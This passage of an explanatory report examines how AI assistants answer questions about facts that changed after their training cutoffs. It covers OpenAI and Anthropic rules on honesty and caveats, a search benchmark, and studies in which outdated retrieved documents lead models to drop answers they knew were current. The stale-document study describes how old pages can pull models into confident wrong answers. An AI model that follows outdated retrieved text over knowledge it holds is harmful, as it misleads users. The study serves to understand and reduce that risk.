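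According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts apply only to some Claude chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on, where rules about when to search would naturally go. None of these prompts apply to the API, which outside developers use to build their own products on Claude.

### OpenAI's rules on honesty

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version requires the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence and to clarify uncertainty where needed (OpenAI, 2025). It also counts an omission as a lie when the assistant deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that suspects C has left the post but answers "C" without saying so would seem to break this rule.

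The rule is harder to apply when the model is confident in C and doesn't suspect that it is outdated. Anthropic's instruction instead depends on the kind of question, which models can usually recognize. A rule for all questions about current officeholders therefore catches some outdated answers that a general instruction to admit doubt would miss, but it also adds warnings to many answers that are still correct.

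Under the 2025 version, explicit instructions from a developer or user can override the honesty rule, so a company could build a product on OpenAI's models that gives names without dates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists an August 18, 2026 update to the document that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. The guidance on premises matters for questions about recent events. If someone asks why C resigned, and C resigned after the model's cutoff, the premise is true but nothing in the training data supports it.

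OpenAI announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats, and Anthropic tells Claude to keep caveats brief. Adding a year to the answer fits these aims better than a general disclaimer does. "C, in 2022" is only two words longer than "C", and the reader learns more from those words than from a sentence about the model's training.

OpenAI tells developers who use its API that knowledge of current events depends on the model, and recommends adding web search or a search of the developer's own files. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Two models from one company can therefore name different people as the holder of the same office when asked on the same day. Users of the Claude apps can switch models mid-conversation, so they may see both names without knowing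 why.

### Whether models search when a fact has changed

If an assistant finds D on the web, it doesn't need to fall back to C. *Look It Up* tested how often assistants find the new answer this way, using 288 questions about roles and similar facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs. In August 2026, it tested two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all at least a generation behind the newest. Each model could search up to twice with its developer's search tool, but the prompt didn't encourage it to. Only the new answer counted as correct.

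| Model | Searched | Correct, all questions | Correct after a search | Share of errors made without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 68% | 78% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 66% | 71% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 61% | 67% | 23% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because every answer given without a search was wrong. (For Sonnet 4.6, a separate breakdown by number of searches implies an overall figure of about 62% instead of 66%.) The models usually searched when a question required it, and most of their errors came after a search.

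A model most needed to fall back to an earlier answer when it answered without searching, which happened on 6 to 13% of questions. The scores don't show whether it did, because "C, in 2024" would count as wrong, as would an undated "C", an invented name or a refusal. For the same reason, the test can't separate outdated answers from invented ones.

The questions cover changes after February 2025, and Anthropic lists August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, so some of the new answers may have been in that data. Sonnet still got none right on the 18 or so questions for which it didn't search.

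Two annotators examined wrong answers from each model and sorted them by cause. Outdated, poor or insufficient pages accounted for 40 to 53%, and badly worded searches for 39 to 47%. In most of the remaining cases, the model had found the right information but didn't use it. These shares are rough. Those for GPT-5 add up to 107%, and the annotators were meant to examine 75 failed searches per model, but the two OpenAI models were too accurate to have had that many. The categories also don't separate outdated pages from poor or insufficient ones.

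A simpler system raised accuracy to between 85 and 91%. It sent every question to Google, had the same model summarize the titles and excerpts of the top two results, and gave the model that summary before it answered. Searching every time eliminated missed searches, but the system also replaced the developers' search tools with Google, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The questions were designed to be easy to look up, with the answer in the first one or two results, so searches about a minor official in a small country would probably fail more often.

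The results give a rough idea of how much fallback could still add. This estimate uses the earlier values of 1 for the current answer, 0.4 for a true dated answer and −1 for a false statement, and assumes that all the errors were false statements. GPT-5 with its built-in search then averages 0.43 per question. If it replaced every error with a true dated answer, it would average 0.83, a gain of 0.40. The largest possible gain for the Google system is only 0.13, because it got only about one question in ten wrong. Fallback is therefore less important with better search, but it could still help.

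### Knowing when a search has failed

A model can fall back after a failed search only if it notices that the search failed, so a model that trusts whatever its search returns will rarely fall back when it should. *Look It Up* has some evidence on this from a second set of 783 questions about facts with a stated date before May 2024, which models answered with and without search, giving their confidence each time. Without search, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points. With search, accuracy rose, but the gap grew to between 17 and 27 points and the models became overconfident.

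The same questions also help check the expected-value example's assumption that a dated answer is right 90% of the time, because they resemble "Who held the post in 2022?" Without search, GPT-5-mini got 52% right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 41%. At that accuracy, either model would do worse by always giving a dated answer than by refusing every question. The published figures for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 are higher, at 76% and 73%, but the paper's own breakdown of results implies that each got about half right at most.

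These averages probably understate how well fallback could work, because a model that falls back chooses the latest year it knows well and can refuse if there isn't one. They still suggest that a small model shouldn't give a dated answer to every question just because its developer tells it to.

Search corrected far more answers than it made wrong. With search, GPT-5-mini corrected 246 of the 363 answers it had got wrong from memory and gave wrong answers to 26 of the 244 questions it had got right. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 295 of 438 and 33 of 243. Each search costs about one cent, so an assistant that can search should generally do so before falling back to an earlier answer. A drift probe could help choose which questions to search for, but at this price a developer could also search for every question about the present.

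### Old pages that replace newer knowledge

Searching can also lead a model to give an older answer than the one it already knows. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, using 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. A search can still find older documents that describe the doctrine and were accurate when written.

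Each model first answered the questions without any document, and only the cases where it gave the current answer were kept. When one outdated document was added with no instruction to trust it, a Qwen model stopped giving the current answer in 37% of cases and a Llama model in 30%. When the models were told to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. These higher rates are less worrying than they look, since a model that follows the document is then following instructions. The lower rates are more relevant to an ordinary search, but they come from only 51 and 53 questions.

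Newer models can make the same mistake even when they know the current answer. Of the 83 medical questions that GPT-5.5 answered correctly without a document, it got 74 wrong when given a single outdated one.

In terms of the running example, the model knows D, finds a page from 2022 that names C, and answers "C". Its latest supported answer was D, so it has gone back further than it needed to. Ahmed and colleagues' measure may also include some milder failures, because it counts any response other than the current answer, even an unclear one. It leaves out every question the model got wrong from memory, where a document could only help. The measure therefore shows a risk of searching but not the overall effect, which was clearly positive in *Look It Up*.

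Most searches return several pages, some of which may be current. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle a mix of current and outdated pages. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find facts that had changed, then wrote questions about those facts and recorded the old and new answers to each. Three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered 10,000 of these questions using a search engine that held both versions of the articles. A correct answer scored 1, an expression of uncertainty 0, and a wrong or misleading answer −1.

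The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.52. When the search returned the current passage, an outdated one next to it lowered performance by at least 20%. When the search returned only outdated passages, the models did worse than with no useful passage. Without a useful passage they tended to say they were unsure, but with an outdated one they gave confident wrong answers.

Ouyang and colleagues used a search engine that ranked older pages lower, and their prompt included the current date, the date each document was last changed and an instruction to prefer the most current information. They didn't tell the models how to respond when every passage was old. In that case, a model could have answered "C, according to a page last changed in June", but the scoring gave no credit for a true older answer, so the results don't show how well such answers would work.

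### The date on a page

A model whose search finds only old pages has the same choice as before. Suppose the newest page it finds is from 2022 and names C. The model can guess at a successor, give C as the current holder, say that it found no current answer, or say that a 2022 page names C. The last response is fallback based on a page instead of memory. It improves on recalling C unaided because the page may state the year, so the model doesn't have to remember it, and because the reader can check the page.

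The model still has to choose the right date. A ministry's website may show yesterday's date because someone corrected a phone number, although the list of officials is from 2022. An article from 2024 may report that C took office in 2021 but leave out whether C is still there. The model can then safely name C as the office holder in 2021, but not in 2024.

Knowing the correct date isn't enough for a model to tell whether an answer still holds. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 cases in which a document's advice was later reversed. They kept the document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, from one when the advice still applied to one when it had been replaced. Four open models changed their answers only slightly, much as a date in the system prompt had little effect on the year implied by a model's verb tenses.

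The two larger models switched to the new answer much more often when the researchers also stated when the old advice had stopped applying. Qwen2.5 72B switched in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The two smaller models improved less. Large models can therefore compare two dates and act on the result, but they often don't work out for themselves that old advice may have expired.

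This helps only if the end date is available. A page written in 2022 can't include C's departure in 2023 unless C had a fixed term. A later page that includes the departure will usually name D as well, so the model won't need to fall back. The result is more useful for laws, medical guidelines and software manuals, because their publishers could mark old versions with the date they stopped applying.

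When only publication dates are available, a system can use them to rank pages before passing the pages to the model. Ahmed and colleagues did this with sets of one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that the model lost fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

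In a separate experiment, models sometimes identified a document as replaced or doubtful and still followed it in their answer. Telling models to state the document's year beside the name might reduce the harm, since readers would at least see that the information was old, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this.

### How readers treat a dated answer

No published study seems to have shown people bare, dated and hedged answers from an assistant and then measured what they believe about the present. The share of readers who ignore or drop the date is therefore unknown, although it could determine whether a dated answer is better than a refusal.

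The closest evidence on whether users want answers to state the year they apply to is indirect. OpenAI says it made its March 2026 update, which reduced caveats, in response to user feedback. Users may well dislike long disclaimers but still welcome a year, so this feedback is weak evidence on the question.

Anthropic's pointer to web search would also be worth testing. In the earlier comparison, refusing was better than a dated answer if it led enough additional readers to look up the post. If as many readers searched after a dated answer with a pointer as after "I don't know", refusing would lose that advantage, and readers who didn't search would still have C's name and a year.
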